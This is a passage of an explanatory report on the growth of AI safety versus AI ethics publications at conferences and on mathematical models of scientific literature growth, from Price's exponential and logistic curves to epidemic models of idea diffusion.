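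AI safety overtook AI ethics in 2025, with 1,282 papers to 1,213. That lead of 69 papers is small enough to depend on how borderline papers were labelled, but it grows to 419 (1,255 to 836) if the three ethics conferences are left out. Ethics had started far ahead, with 318 papers in 2020, and grew by about 31% a year (calculated from Silva and Oduro's counts).

### The dispute over the narrow definition

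Silva and Oduro argue that the narrow definition treats harm to some people as a catastrophe and harm to Black people as mere bias. They draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who wrote that modern Western thought takes the white middle-class man to represent all of humanity. They think AI safety repeats this mistake by treating extinction and weapons of mass destruction as threats to everyone, while leaving discrimination to a separate field with less influence over companies and governments. Most companies' frameworks for dangerous capabilities, for example, have no threshold at which racial discrimination by a model would require action.

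Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's data mention race, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. This is partly because their definition puts most research on social bias in the ethics class. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem, and they also examined how abstracts describe racial harm, whichever class the paper was in. Of 254 papers focused on race, only 3 described the harm in safety terms.

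Some of the other papers were about safety methods themselves. Researchers had found that alignment training and toxic-language filters, both intended to make language models less harmful, can disadvantage speakers of African American English. These papers are the best support for Silva and Oduro's argument, because a safety method that harms the people it is supposed to protect has failed, whether one considers extinction or discrimination more important.

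There are also good reasons to count the narrow field separately. A narrow count matches companies' risk frameworks, leaves out general reliability work, and reveals trends that a broader count would hide. If Silva and Oduro had added ethics to safety, their 2020 count would have been 352 instead of 34, and the later surge in research on misalignment and misuse would be much harder to see. The two fields also use different methods. About 10% of the ethics papers use studies of people, compared with 1% of the safety papers.

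Some people defend the narrow focus as a matter of priorities. Silva and Oduro quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who considers machines that surpass human intelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Others object that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that are already happening, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". Publication counts give this argument only limited support. The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share stayed between about 5% and 7%. But the counts can't show how much more ethics research there would have been if safety had attracted less funding.

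### How far the two datasets confirm each other

The rates of 109% and 107% support each other less than their closeness suggests. They cover different years, and the tracker's rate over 2020–2025 is 96%. More importantly, the datasets contain many of the same papers. Papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS make up 59% of Silva and Oduro's corpus, and the two datasets have identical totals for these conferences in 2020, 2022 and 2023.

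The methods are similar too. Both projects sorted papers into four classes with nearly the same names, and both used DeepSeek models, given only titles and abstracts. If such a model tends to misclassify a certain kind of paper, both counts are likely to contain the error. The agreement therefore shows that the result is repeatable under one definition, but it is little evidence of what other definitions would give.

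Silva and Oduro's check with Gemma 4 is a better test of the model. With the sample weighted to match the corpus, the two models agreed for 98% of papers on whether to keep them as safety or ethics research. But Gemma had the same instructions, so the check doesn't test the definition.

Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification, and they identified papers using keywords and then a Gemini model. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of these safety papers to their own corpus, where they had classified only 27% as safety and the rest mostly as reliability research (31%) or general machine learning (32%). For ethics papers, the two projects agreed 81% of the time.

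The overall totals do not show this disagreement. Roytburg and Miller labelled 2,874 papers as purely about safety, or 2.8% of the 102,329 papers they collected, while safety papers make up 3.1% of Silva and Oduro's corpus. The corpora differ somewhat, but two counts can produce similar shares from largely different papers.

### The jump from 2023 to 2024

In both datasets, the number of safety papers grew fastest in recent years between 2023 and 2024. It rose 3.7-fold in the tracker, from 101 to 370, and 3.6-fold in Silva and Oduro's data, from 160 to 580. The conferences grew by about 35% in both datasets, so most of the increase came from safety's share of papers, which rose 2.7-fold in each.

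Silva and Oduro link the jump to safety's growing institutional prominence in 2023 and to the spread of chat models. The timing is consistent with this, since peer review takes months and many papers accepted in 2024 would have reported work from 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

Some of the growth may come from existing researchers who changed the systems they study. Silva and Oduro count research on adversarial robustness as safety if the model is a large language model, and as reliability if it is a narrow image classifier. The distinction is defensible, since a chatbot can help with a cyberattack and an image classifier cannot. But it means that someone who attacked image classifiers in 2021 and chatbots in 2024 would enter the safety count without changing specialty.

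### From robustness to interpretability

According to the tracker's compilers, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, overtook it in 2023. Research on monitoring, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour grew from almost nothing.

In Silva and Oduro's data, by contrast, interpretability and closely related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while research on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Part of the difference may arise because they classed robustness research on narrow image models as reliability. They also included language-processing conferences, which may have published more of the early interpretability work.

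The early percentages are unreliable. The tracker has 26 safety papers for 2020 and Silva and Oduro have 34, so labeling a few papers differently could change the order of the topics. A topic's share can also fall while its number of papers grows. In Silva and Oduro's data, interpretability and related work grew from 19 papers in 2020 to about 417 in 2025, calculated from their percentages. The share of agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems, fell from 18% to 0.6%, but the number of papers rose from 6 to about 8.

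The two datasets agree better on the overall mix of topics. Interpretability is the largest topic in both, with 28% of the tracker's safety papers and 35% of Silva and Oduro's. In the tracker, 13% of safety papers are on adversarial robustness and 12% are on red-teaming, where researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. In Silva and Oduro's dataset, the shares are 6% and 19%. The two topics add up to 25% in each dataset, so the models probably labelled similar papers differently. The decline of adversarial robustness may be partly due to researchers now calling the same kind of work red-teaming.

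Counts for small topics are much less consistent. The tracker has 101 papers on control (preventing harm from a model that may be misaligned), scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risk, while Silva and Oduro count 28. The tracker includes 2026, which accounts for some of the gap, but it also covers far fewer conferences.

### Why the conference rates exceed ETO's

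The conference growth rates are about three times ETO's 33% a year, apparently mainly because the definitions of safety research differ. Adding ethics papers to Silva and Oduro's safety papers lowers the growth rate from 107% to 48% a year for the same conferences and years. The combined category only roughly matches ETO's definition, since it includes privacy research and leaves out the reliability class.

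A count of "responsible AI" papers also suggests that broader fields grow more slowly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes fairness, privacy, environmental sustainability and other concerns in responsible AI, as well as safety. The previous edition, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counts 992 responsible AI papers at leading AI conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, an increase of 28.8%. The number of narrow safety papers more than tripled over the same year.

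| Count | Years | Average annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow safety, three conferences (tracker) | 2019–2025 | 109% |
| Narrow safety, three conferences (tracker) | 2019–2023 | 83% |
| Narrow safety, ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 2020–2025 | 107% |
| Narrow safety, ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 2020–2023 | 68% |
| Safety and ethics, ten conferences (Silva and Oduro) | 2020–2025 | 48% |
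| Responsible AI, leading conferences (Stanford HAI) | 2023–2024 | 29% |
| Broad safety, whole literature (ETO) | 2018–2023 | 33% |

All the rates except Stanford HAI's are calculated from published counts or percentages. The rates also depend on the years covered. ETO's figures end in 2023, just before the largest jump at the conferences. When the conference counts also stop in 2023, their growth rates fall to between 68% and 83%, a little over twice ETO's.

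The growth rate also depends on the starting count. The tracker's annual count rose 83-fold, from nine papers in 2019 to 744 in 2025, an increase of 735. ETO's 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 imply about 3,300 in the first year, assuming steady growth, and adding 735 papers to that number would increase it by 22%. High percentage growth is common when a new topic starts with very few papers, and it becomes harder to sustain as the count rises.

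Finally, the large conferences have grown faster than AI research in general. The tracker's three conferences grew by 29% a year from 2019 to 2025. ETO's count of all AI articles grew by 121% from 2017 to 2022, or about 17% a year. A topic that kept a constant share of both would therefore have grown faster at the conferences. These explanations overlap, so their effects can't be added up to explain the exact difference.

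### Comparison with AI research as a whole

An older estimate gives a higher growth rate for AI research. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) reported that the number of papers posted each month in four AI and machine learning categories on arXiv was doubling roughly every 23 months, or growing about 44% a year. Narrow safety research at the tracker's conferences grew much faster, at 109% a year, a rate that quadruples the count in 23 months.

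The 23-month estimate describes the period before ChatGPT and should not be used as a current rate. It also measures preprints, whose number can grow because researchers write more papers or because more researchers use arXiv. The number of AI safety papers at the tracker's three conferences grew 4.5-fold between 2019 and 2025. If it had doubled every 23 months, it would have grown almost 9-fold.

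In ETO's corpus, broad safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. ETO's 33% for safety is below the 44% for AI preprints, but the two figures come from different corpora, so the gap doesn't show that safety's share of AI research was shrinking.

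## Exponential and logistic models of scientific literatures

Forecasting from an average growth rate requires an assumption about whether that rate will last. The two classic assumptions about scientific literatures come from Derek de Solla Price, a physicist and historian of science. He claimed that science grows in proportion to its size, and that this growth must eventually level off because people and money are limited.

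### Price's two claims

Price (1951), in *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science*, plotted the total number of abstracts published since 1900 in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal that summarised new physics papers, and found that the total grew exponentially between the two world wars. He thought a doubling time of ten or eleven years was typical of such periods. His explanation was that each discovery stimulates others, so an expanding subject attracts new researchers at a rate proportional to its activity.

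Price later put numbers on this idea in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), using citations. He estimated that the average paper receives one citation a year and that it takes about 12 citations to make a new paper. Every 12 existing papers therefore lead to one new paper a year, or growth of about 8%. This is closer to an accounting identity than a causal explanation, because new papers create the citations. The 8% rate also doesn't fit well with Price's estimate of long-run growth. At 8% a year, a literature doubles in 9 years and would grow about ten-billion-fold in 300 years. Price put the actual increase over nearly 300 years at a little under a million-fold, which implies a doubling time of about 15 years.

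The second claim rests on the fact that science can't outgrow the society that pays for it. Price wrote in his 1963 book *Little Science, Big Science* that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History). In their foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Merton and Garfield treat this levelling off as more important than the exponential growth before it.

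Price believed that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling short of its old trend since about 1950, and he expected a "virtual breakdown" between 1980 and 1995. He thought newer scientific countries might keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

Derek de Solla Price's plot of the number of scientific journals shows how far an exponential extrapolation can miss. The number grew tenfold every 50 years. Goodstein (1994) pointed out in *The Big Crunch* that the line reaches a million journals by 2000, while the real number in the 1990s was about 40,000.

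### The exponential and logistic equations

In exponential growth, the rate of increase is proportional to the current size:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = by \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad y(t) = y_0e^{bt}$$

Here $y$ is the number of papers, $t$ is time in years, $y_0$ is the number at the start, and $b$ is the growth constant. The annual growth rate is $g = e^b - 1$, so a growth constant of 0.05 means growth of 5.1% a year. The gap between $b$ and $g$ is wider when growth is fast, and growth of 50% a year corresponds to $b = 0.405$.

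Logistic growth adds a ceiling, $C$:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = by\left(1-\frac{y}{C}\right) \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad y(t) = \frac{C}{1+\frac{C-y_0}{y_0}\,e^{-bt}}$$

The term in brackets is the unused fraction of the ceiling. When the count is 1% of the ceiling, it grows at 99% of the unrestricted rate, so the curve looks exponential. At half the ceiling it grows at half the unrestricted rate, and near the ceiling it hardly grows. In Price's version the ceiling comes from limited resources, but the same equation appears in models where researchers pick up topics from one another.

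Suppose an invented field publishes 100 papers in year 0, with $b = 0.405$ and, in the logistic case, a ceiling of 2,000 papers a year. After six years of exponential growth it publishes 100 × 1.5⁶, or 1,139 papers. For the logistic path, $(C-y_0)/y_0$ is 19 and $e^{-6b}$ is 0.0878, so the count is

$$\frac{2{,}000}{1 + 19 \times 0.0878} \approx 750$$

The table follows both paths for 20 years, along with one example each of the Gompertz and segmented models.

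| Year | Exponential | Logistic | Gompertz | Segmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 225 | 212 | 199 | 225 |
| 4 | 506 | 421 | 337 | 506 |
| 6 | 1,139 | 750 | 507 | 729 |
| 8 | 2,563 | 1,149 | 694 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 1,504 | 884 | 1,512 |
| 12 | 12,975 | 1,745 | 1,066 | 2,177 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 1,989 | 1,601 | 9,360 |

After two years the logistic count is only 6% below the exponential count, a gap that a few misclassified papers could produce. By year 10 it is about a quarter of the exponential count. The logistic count grows fastest just after year 7, when it passes half its ceiling, and its curve is symmetric around that point. *Publication growth in science*, a book chapter on these models, describes Price's curve as a symmetric S and adds that researchers have suggested several other types of model, none of them generally accepted.

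Price got his 30 to 45 years by calculating that logistic growth takes about three doubling times to pass from free to saturated growth, whatever the ceiling. In three doubling times, measured at the unrestricted rate, a logistic count rises from 26% to 74% of its ceiling. A broader definition of the transition, from 10% to 90%, gives more than six doubling times, or roughly 63 to 95 years with Price's figures.

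The meaning of the ceiling also depends on whether $y$ is the annual or the cumulative count. A field at its annual ceiling publishes the same number of papers every year, while a field at its cumulative ceiling publishes nothing, because any new paper would raise the total. Limited staff and money are a reason to expect an annual ceiling, but a cumulative ceiling would require researchers to abandon the subject.

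### Gompertz curves and segmented growth

The Gompertz curve also has a ceiling but approaches it differently:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = ky\ln\frac{C}{y} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad y(t) = C\exp\left(-\ln\frac{C}{y_0}\;e^{-kt}\right)$$

The parameter $k$ sets how quickly the relative growth rate, $(dy/dt)/y$, declines. This rate shrinks by the same percentage every year from the beginning, so there is no early phase of nearly constant growth. The Gompertz column in the table uses $k = 0.13$, which makes the rate shrink by 12% a year. The Gompertz path has the same ceiling as the logistic path and similar first-year growth, but it has 884 papers in year 10, compared with 1,504 on the logistic path.

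A Gompertz count rises fastest at 37% of its ceiling ($1/e$), compared with 50% for a logistic count, and then approaches the ceiling slowly. In year 20 the invented field is still 20% below its ceiling. This shape suits a literature that takes off quickly and matures slowly, but it makes the ceiling hard to estimate because so much of the growth comes late.

Segmented exponential growth has no ceiling. It assumes constant percentage growth within each period and a different rate in the next. With one break, at time $a$, the formula is

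$$\ln y(t) = \begin{cases} b_0 + b_1t & \text{if } t \le a \\ b_0 + b_1a + b_2(t-a) & \text{if } t > a \end{cases}$$

The constant $b_0$ is the logarithm of the starting count, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the growth constants before and after the break. On a logarithmic scale this gives two straight lines that meet at the break. The fitting procedure estimates the date of the break along with the growth constants, so nobody has to choose the date in advance. The percentage growth rate can rise, fall or turn negative at a break, whereas on a logistic or Gompertz curve that starts below its ceiling it can only fall.

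This flexibility is more useful for describing past growth than for forecasting. The formula does not specify when the next break will come, so a forecast extends the last segment. In the table, the segmented path grows by 50% a year until year 4 and by 20% a year afterwards. From year 6 to year 10 it stays within 10% of the logistic path, so the two might be indistinguishable in noisy data from those years. By year 20 the segmented count is almost five times the logistic count.

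### Three and a half centuries of papers

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested several of these models on publications from all of science. They used data up to 2018 from four databases: Dimensions (usable from 1670), Microsoft Academic (from 1805), Scopus (from 1866) and the Web of Science (from 1905). They fitted the cumulative counts from all four together, letting each database have its own starting level and growth rate around a shared curve. They filled in missing early data with statistical estimates, which makes the results before 1900 less certain.

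A single exponential curve gave growth of 4.10% a year and a doubling time of 17.3 years. To find out whether another model described the data better, they used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\text{BIC} = p\ln n - 2\ln L$$

$L$ is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed data are under the model with its best-fitting parameters. A better fit raises $L$ and lowers the BIC. The first term, in which $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ is the number of observations, penalises complexity. Without it, a model with more segments would never score worse than one with fewer, because extra segments can always fit the data at least as closely. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. Only differences between scores matter, so negative values have no special meaning. If two models were equally plausible beforehand, a gap of 10 points corresponds to odds of roughly 150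 to 1 in favour of the model with the lower score.

| Model | All publications | Life sciences | Physical and technical sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exponential | 2,018.6 | 2,693.5 | 3,346.3 |
| One logistic | 2,206.1 | 2,723.6 | 3,331.1 |
| Two exponential segments | 67.2 | 2,308.8 | 3,251.8 |
| Three segments | −359.8 | −190.3 | 365.5 |
| Four segments | −549.85 | −315.6 | 75.6 |
| Five segments | −549.89 | 1,478.0 | 12.3 |

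For all publications, a single exponential curve fits better than a single logistic curve by more than 187 points, and segmented growth beats both by far more. Bornmann and colleagues reject logistic growth on this basis. But in their table for the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve scores about 15 points better than the exponential, so the rejection doesn't hold for every field. Neither curve describes these sciences well, since even a two-segment model fits better.

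The four-segment and five-segment models have almost the same score for all publications. The five-segment score for the life sciences looks like a failure of the fitting procedure. A five-segment model can reproduce any four-segment model, so its score should be worse by no more than the penalty for the extra parameters, which is a little over 20 points, but in the table it is worse by almost 1,800. Bornmann and colleagues say that getting the estimates to converge was their main difficulty, especially for models with many segments.

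They interpret the segmented result for all publications as four historical phases.

| Phase | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

The fast growth of the nineteenth century coincides with industrialisation, and the slower phase after 1881 includes two economic depressions and both world wars. These are plausible explanations, but Bornmann and colleagues proposed them after finding the breaks and did not test them. A slowdown can also be temporary. Growth fell from 5.62% to 3.78% after 1881, and someone with these data in 1950 might have concluded that science was approaching its ceiling. Growth then rose again and stayed above 5% for more than six decades.

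The evidence against Price's second claim is weaker than the BIC scores suggest, because Bornmann and colleagues tested a ceiling only in a model with one segment. That model uses one growth constant and one ceiling for the whole period from Newton's time to 2018. It would probably fit poorly even if science had recently begun to level off, because growth sped up in the nineteenth century. They considered a series of S-shaped segments implausible given their earlier work, but they did not try several exponential segments followed by a single logistic one, which would be much closer to what Price described.

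Their separate analysis of British publications tests Price's timetable more directly, since he expected the older scientific nations to saturate first. The cumulative number of British papers grew by 8.65% a year from 1959 to 1983 and by 6.42% after that. The slowdown falls within Price's window of 1980 to 1995, but growth of 6.42% is far from a breakdown and is faster than the 5.93% of Britain's early industrial period. In an excerpt from *The Price of Big Science* published by Digital Scholarship, Wagner and Kim write that worldwide scientific output still appears to be growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction.

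### The problem with fitting cumulative counts

Cumulative counts smooth away slowdowns as well as random variation, especially in an old literature, because each new year adds only a small part to a large total. Price recommended them in 1951 because they smooth a series automatically and, he wrote, "without loss of accuracy".

If annual output has grown by 5.08% a year for a long time, the rate that Bornmann and colleagues found for the period since 1952, the latest year's papers make up 4.8% of all papers ever published. If annual output then stayed constant for ten years, it would end up 39% below its old trend. The cumulative count would still be growing by 3.4% a year and would be less than 10% below trend, a gap that is almost invisible at the right-hand edge of a logarithmic chart covering 350 years.

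The delay is shorter in a young field. If annual output has doubled every year, half of all papers come from the latest year. If annual output then stopped growing, cumulative growth would fall from 100% to 50% the following year.

Cumulative counts also make a fit look more certain than it is. An unusually productive year raises the total for that year and every later year, so a curve that is too low one year will probably be too low the next. Bornmann and colleagues assumed that these errors were independent, arguing that any correlation was negligible because the model explained more than 99% of the variance. However, almost any smooth rising curve explains most of the variance in a total that can only go up. Because the errors are correlated, several hundred yearly totals contain much less information than the same number of independent observations. The BIC gaps therefore overstate the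 evidence, both the 187 points against the logistic curve for all of science and the 15 points in its favour for the physical and technical sciences.

Fitting annual counts is safer. In an earlier paper also titled *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) did this for 38.5 million Web of Science publications from 1980 to 2012. They found exponential growth of about 3% a year, a doubling time of about 24 years.

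This is well below the later study's 5.08%, partly because the Web of Science is more selective than the other databases. Cumulative counts could explain some of the remaining difference. If annual output had grown by 5.08% until 1980 and by 3% afterwards, the cumulative count would still have grown by an average of 4.0% a year from 1980 to 2018.

Bornmann and Mutz also looked further back by counting the references in those publications by the cited work's year, a total of 756 million references to work from 1650 onwards. Growth was below 1% a year until about 1750, just under 3% until the period between the world wars, and about 8% from then until around 2000. But authors cite recent work more than old work, so the number of references rises towards the present even when output is constant. Bornmann and Mutz accept that their 8% is probably too high for this reason.

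### Why fields level off while science grows

Science as a whole can grow exponentially even if every field in it eventually stops growing. Suppose a new group of fields appears each decade and levels off at twice the annual output of the previous group, so the groups settle at 100, 200, 400 and 800 papers a year. Total annual output is then 100, 300, 700 and 1,500 papers, and its growth gets closer to doubling each decade. This works only while each new group is larger than the last, so it delays Price's limit on people and money but does not remove it.

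Price's 1951 paper gives a well-documented example, the mathematical theory of determinants and matrices. The cumulative number of papers doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880. After that it grew linearly, so annual output was roughly constant. Price's formula implies about 1,160 papers by 1880 and just under 70 new ones a year. At that pace the total would have reached nearly 6,000 by 1949, whereas continued exponential growth would have taken it to about 67,000.

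Price thought a change in the field was a more likely explanation for the end of exponential growth than less complete sources. New discoveries attract researchers to a subject, and once the most active research moves elsewhere, recruitment slows until it only replaces people who leave. A constant number of researchers then produces a constant number of papers. Some papers are probably missing from his count, because he had no data for 1920 to 1930 and used different sources after that. But the sources would have had to miss about nine papers in ten to hide continued exponential growth.

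He also suspected that levelling off partly reflects how people draw the boundaries of a field. If researchers move from one topic to a closely related one, the number of papers on the first topic levels off, even though the researchers may be as productive as ever and a count that includes both topics may keep rising.

There is broader evidence from Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, who studied 1.46 million arXiv preprints posted up to 2018. They treated each of arXiv's 175 subject tags as a field and calculated its share of all preprints each year. They then fitted a Gumbel curve, a lopsided hump that rises quickly and falls slowly:

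$$G(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}\,e^{-e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time since the field's first article, $\alpha$ is when its share peaks, and $\beta$ sets the width of the hump. The area under this curve up to time $t$ is $e^{-e^{-(t-\alpha)/\beta}}$, which is a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 1 and $k = 1/\beta$. So if a field's yearly share follows a Gumbel curve, the running total of its shares follows a Gompertz curve.

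Singh and colleagues found that the Gumbel curve passed their test of fit for 66 of 72 fields. They had selected only fields with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of it. This excluded fields that were still rising, so the result describes how fields decline after they peak and can't show that every field will decline.

A field can also lose share without publishing fewer papers. ArXiv as a whole was doubling every six years, or growing by about 12% a year, so a field could lose almost 11% of its share annually and still publish as many papers as before. Late in a Gumbel curve, the share falls at a nearly constant proportional rate of $1/\beta$. If arXiv kept growing at the same pace, any field with $\beta$ above about 8.7 years would publish more papers each year while its share shrank towards zero.

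Annual output may have levelled off in research on two nanomaterials, nanotubes and fullerenes. StatNano, a statistics portal, counted 20,158 articles on nanotubes in 2019, only 0.8% more than the year before. Articles on fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, rose by 1.0% to 3,055. Articles on graphene, a newer carbon material, rose by 11.9% to 34,650. Price would have expected this pattern if researchers were moving from older materials to a newer one. The evidence is weak, because a single year of slow growth could be a pause and the figures don't show where graphene's new authors came from.

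## Models in which ideas spread between researchers

Exponential and logistic curves describe only the growth of a literature, but some models also describe the people who write it. These models derive the growth curve from how many people could enter a field, how often they encounter its ideas, how long they take to publish, and how soon they leave. Most of them borrow their equations from epidemiology.

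### The analogy with disease

*Communication and Epidemic Processes* (Goffman and Newill, 1967) argues that epidemic theory applies to any process that transmits information within a population. *Knowledge epidemics and population dynamics models for describing idea diffusion* (Vitanov and Ausloos, 2012) explains how this works in science. A published paper carries an idea from one researcher to another, much as a mosquito carries malaria. After a delay, a researcher who catches the idea writes papers that can pass it to others.

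Daley and Kendall, in *Epidemics and Rumours*, warned that the analogy with disease can mislead about the general pattern of spread. In their rumour model, people may stop spreading a rumour when they meet others who already know it, whereas patients recover from a disease on their own. A disease spreads only if patients infect others faster than they recover, but a rumour has no such threshold because its spreaders rarely meet anyone who has heard it at first. A researcher who drops a topic because it has become crowded behaves more like a rumour-spreader than a recovering patient.

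The SEIR model sorts everyone who might work on a topic into four groups. Susceptible people ($S$) are potential entrants who haven't met the idea. Exposed people ($E$) have met it and are learning to use it, but haven't published on it. Infected people ($I$) are active authors, and recovered people ($R$) have stopped publishing on the topic. With a fixed pool of $N$ people, the equations are

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\frac{SI}{N} \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = \beta\frac{SI}{N} - \kappa E \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \kappa E - \gamma I \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = \gamma I$$

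The contact rate $\beta$ is the number of people one active author would draw in each year if everyone else were still susceptible. Training takes $1/\kappa$ years on average, and an author stays active for $1/\gamma$ years. An early author therefore draws in $\beta/\gamma$ people over their active period, which epidemiologists call the basic reproductive number, $R_0$. The field grows if $R_0$ is above 1. As the susceptible pool shrinks, only a fraction $S/N$ of contacts reach a susceptible person, so the condition for growth becomes $R_0 \times S/N > 1$.

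Suppose an invented field has a pool of 1,000 people, of whom 10 are already active. Let $\beta = 1$, $\kappa = 0.5$ (two years of training) and $\gamma = 0.2$ (five active years), so $R_0$ is 5. In the first year, 1 × 990 × 10 / 1,000, or 9.9 people, start training and two authors leave. Repeating the calculation in one-year steps gives these numbers:

| Year | Potential entrants | In training | Active authors | Left |
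|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 946 | 24 | 21 | 9 |
| 8 | 820 | 73 | 70 | 37 |
| 12 | 513 | 166 | 196 | 125 |
| 16 | 153 | 165 | 350 | 333 |
| 20 | 27 | 51 | 308 | 614 |

The number of active authors grows by about 35% a year from year 4 to year 8, but by 16% a year from year 12 to year 16. The growth condition fails in year 16, once fewer than 200 potential entrants remain. The number of active authors still rises until year 17, when it reaches 362, because people already in training keep arriving. It then falls, although the cumulative count of authors rises from 765 in year 17 to 922 in year 20.

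$R_0$ measures how far an idea can spread but not how fast it spreads. Without the training period, $R_0$ would still be 5, but the number of active authors would initially grow by about 80% a year instead of 37%.

The size of the pool is also hard to estimate from early growth. With a pool of 10,000 people instead of 1,000 and the same rates, the invented field has 76 active authors in year 8 instead of 70. But it could eventually have roughly ten times as many authors as it could with the smaller pool.

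### Topics that run out of problems

Daley studied the spread of news, and Nowakowska discussed similar models for scientific papers. In the version that Vitanov and Ausloos present, a topic consists of $P$ problems, each worth one paper. If $x_t$ is the number of papers in year $t$ and $X_t$ is the cumulative count, then

$$x_{t+1} = b\,x_t\,(P - X_t)$$

Recent papers prompt new ones, but each paper also uses up a problem. The product $bP$ is roughly the initial yearly growth factor. With 2,000 problems, $bP = 1.5$ and 100 papers in year 1, the annual counts are 100, 143, 188, 221, 224, 189, 132 and 80. Output peaks in year 5 and then falls sharply. Nearly a third of the problems are never solved, because too few recent papers remain to draw attention to them.

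Dividing both sides by $x_t$ gives a simple test. The growth multiple, $x_{t+1}/x_t$, should fall in a straight line as the cumulative count rises, and output peaks when the multiple reaches 1. The model cannot produce faster growth later unless new problems appear, as they do in AI safety because each new kind of AI system can fail in new ways.

A related model follows scientists as well as papers. Each year a fraction $a$ of the $u_t$ scientists leave, and each paper attracts $c$ new ones:

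$$u_{t+1} = (1-a)u_t + c\,x_t \qquad x_{t+1} = \left[1-(1-b)^{u_t}\right](P - X_t)$$

Here $b$ is the chance that one scientist solves a given problem in a year. If $b$ is 0.001, then 100 scientists solve 9.5% of the remaining problems in a year and 1,000 scientists solve 63%. Ten times as many scientists produce less than seven times as many papers, because some scientists solve the same problem.

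### Outside influence and imitation

In an epidemic model, a field with no authors stays empty forever, because only active authors can recruit. The Bass model, which marketing researchers use for the uptake of new products, adds recruitment from outside. If $A$ people out of a possible $K$ have entered a field, then

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \left(p + q\frac{A}{K}\right)(K - A)$$

The coefficient $p$ measures outside influence, such as news coverage or a funding call, which reaches everyone equally. The coefficient $q$ measures imitation, which strengthens as more people enter. The model reduces to the logistic equation when $p = 0$. If $q = 0$, entry is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the growth curve is not S-shaped.

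Suppose that $K$ is 1,000, $p$ is 0.01 and $q$ is 0.4. Outside influence brings in the first 10 or so people, but imitation becomes stronger once 25 have joined. Entry peaks after 9.0 years. If a funder doubled $p$, the peak would come after 7.1 years, but the field would still level off at 1,000 people. A programme can therefore speed up early growth, but it changes the eventual size of the field only if it also persuades people outside the pool to consider entering.

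The standard model keeps $p$ constant, so it cannot represent a sudden event such as the release of ChatGPT. A burst of outside attention would need its own term, with a date and a size.

### The spread of Feynman diagrams

Feynman diagrams are drawings physicists use to organise calculations about particles. Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, fitted epidemic models to the diagrams' spread through the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. They counted authors by going through each country's main physics journal page by page, from 1949 to 1954 for the United States and Japan and from 1952 to 1959 for the Soviet Union. Citations would have been misleading because some authors cited the original papers without using the diagrams, and others did the reverse.

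They compared three models. The SIR model has no training period. The SEI model has one but no recovered group, though people can still leave the population. The SEIZ model adds sceptics ($Z$), who turn potential entrants against the idea. The best fits gave very different values of $R_0$:

| Model | United States | Japan | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR | 12.0 | 49.6 | 5.7 |
| SEI | 37.7 | 150.1 | 53.3 |
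| SEIZ | 18.4 | 74.8 | 18.8 |

Japan ranks first in every model, which matches the historical evidence that its physicists had organised themselves to share new techniques quickly. The $R_0$ values are much less reliable than this ranking. They are high mainly because the fits imply that people keep using the diagrams for decades, which is hard to establish from six to eight years of data. The fitting procedure capped this period of use at 40 years, and the best SEI and SEIZ fits for the United States are at the cap. A cap of 80 years would have allowed an $R_0$ about twice as high.

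Bettencourt and colleagues prefer the SEIZ model, partly because it fits best. But it has 12 parameters to the SEI model's 7, and they did not penalise the extra ones. For the Soviet Union, the SEIZ model fit no better than the SEI model. The data also could not determine whether users of the diagrams or sceptics would eventually prevail, so the team allowed only fits in which the users prevail, as they did in reality.

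Historical records provided a separate check on the fitted rates. More than 80% of the early users were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, and nearly all learned the diagrams through repeated personal contact. The SEI model gave training periods of five to eight months for Japan and the Soviet Union, which are too short for people who typically trained for years. Its estimate of three to four years for the United States was more plausible.

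### Six scientific fields

The same approach can cover larger fields if database searches replace hand counts. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, used keyword and citation searches to find the authors in six fields. They then fitted an SEIR model, adding a supply of new potential entrants and a term for further contact with active authors, which leads exposed people to publish sooner. The training and active periods below are calculated from their fitted rates.

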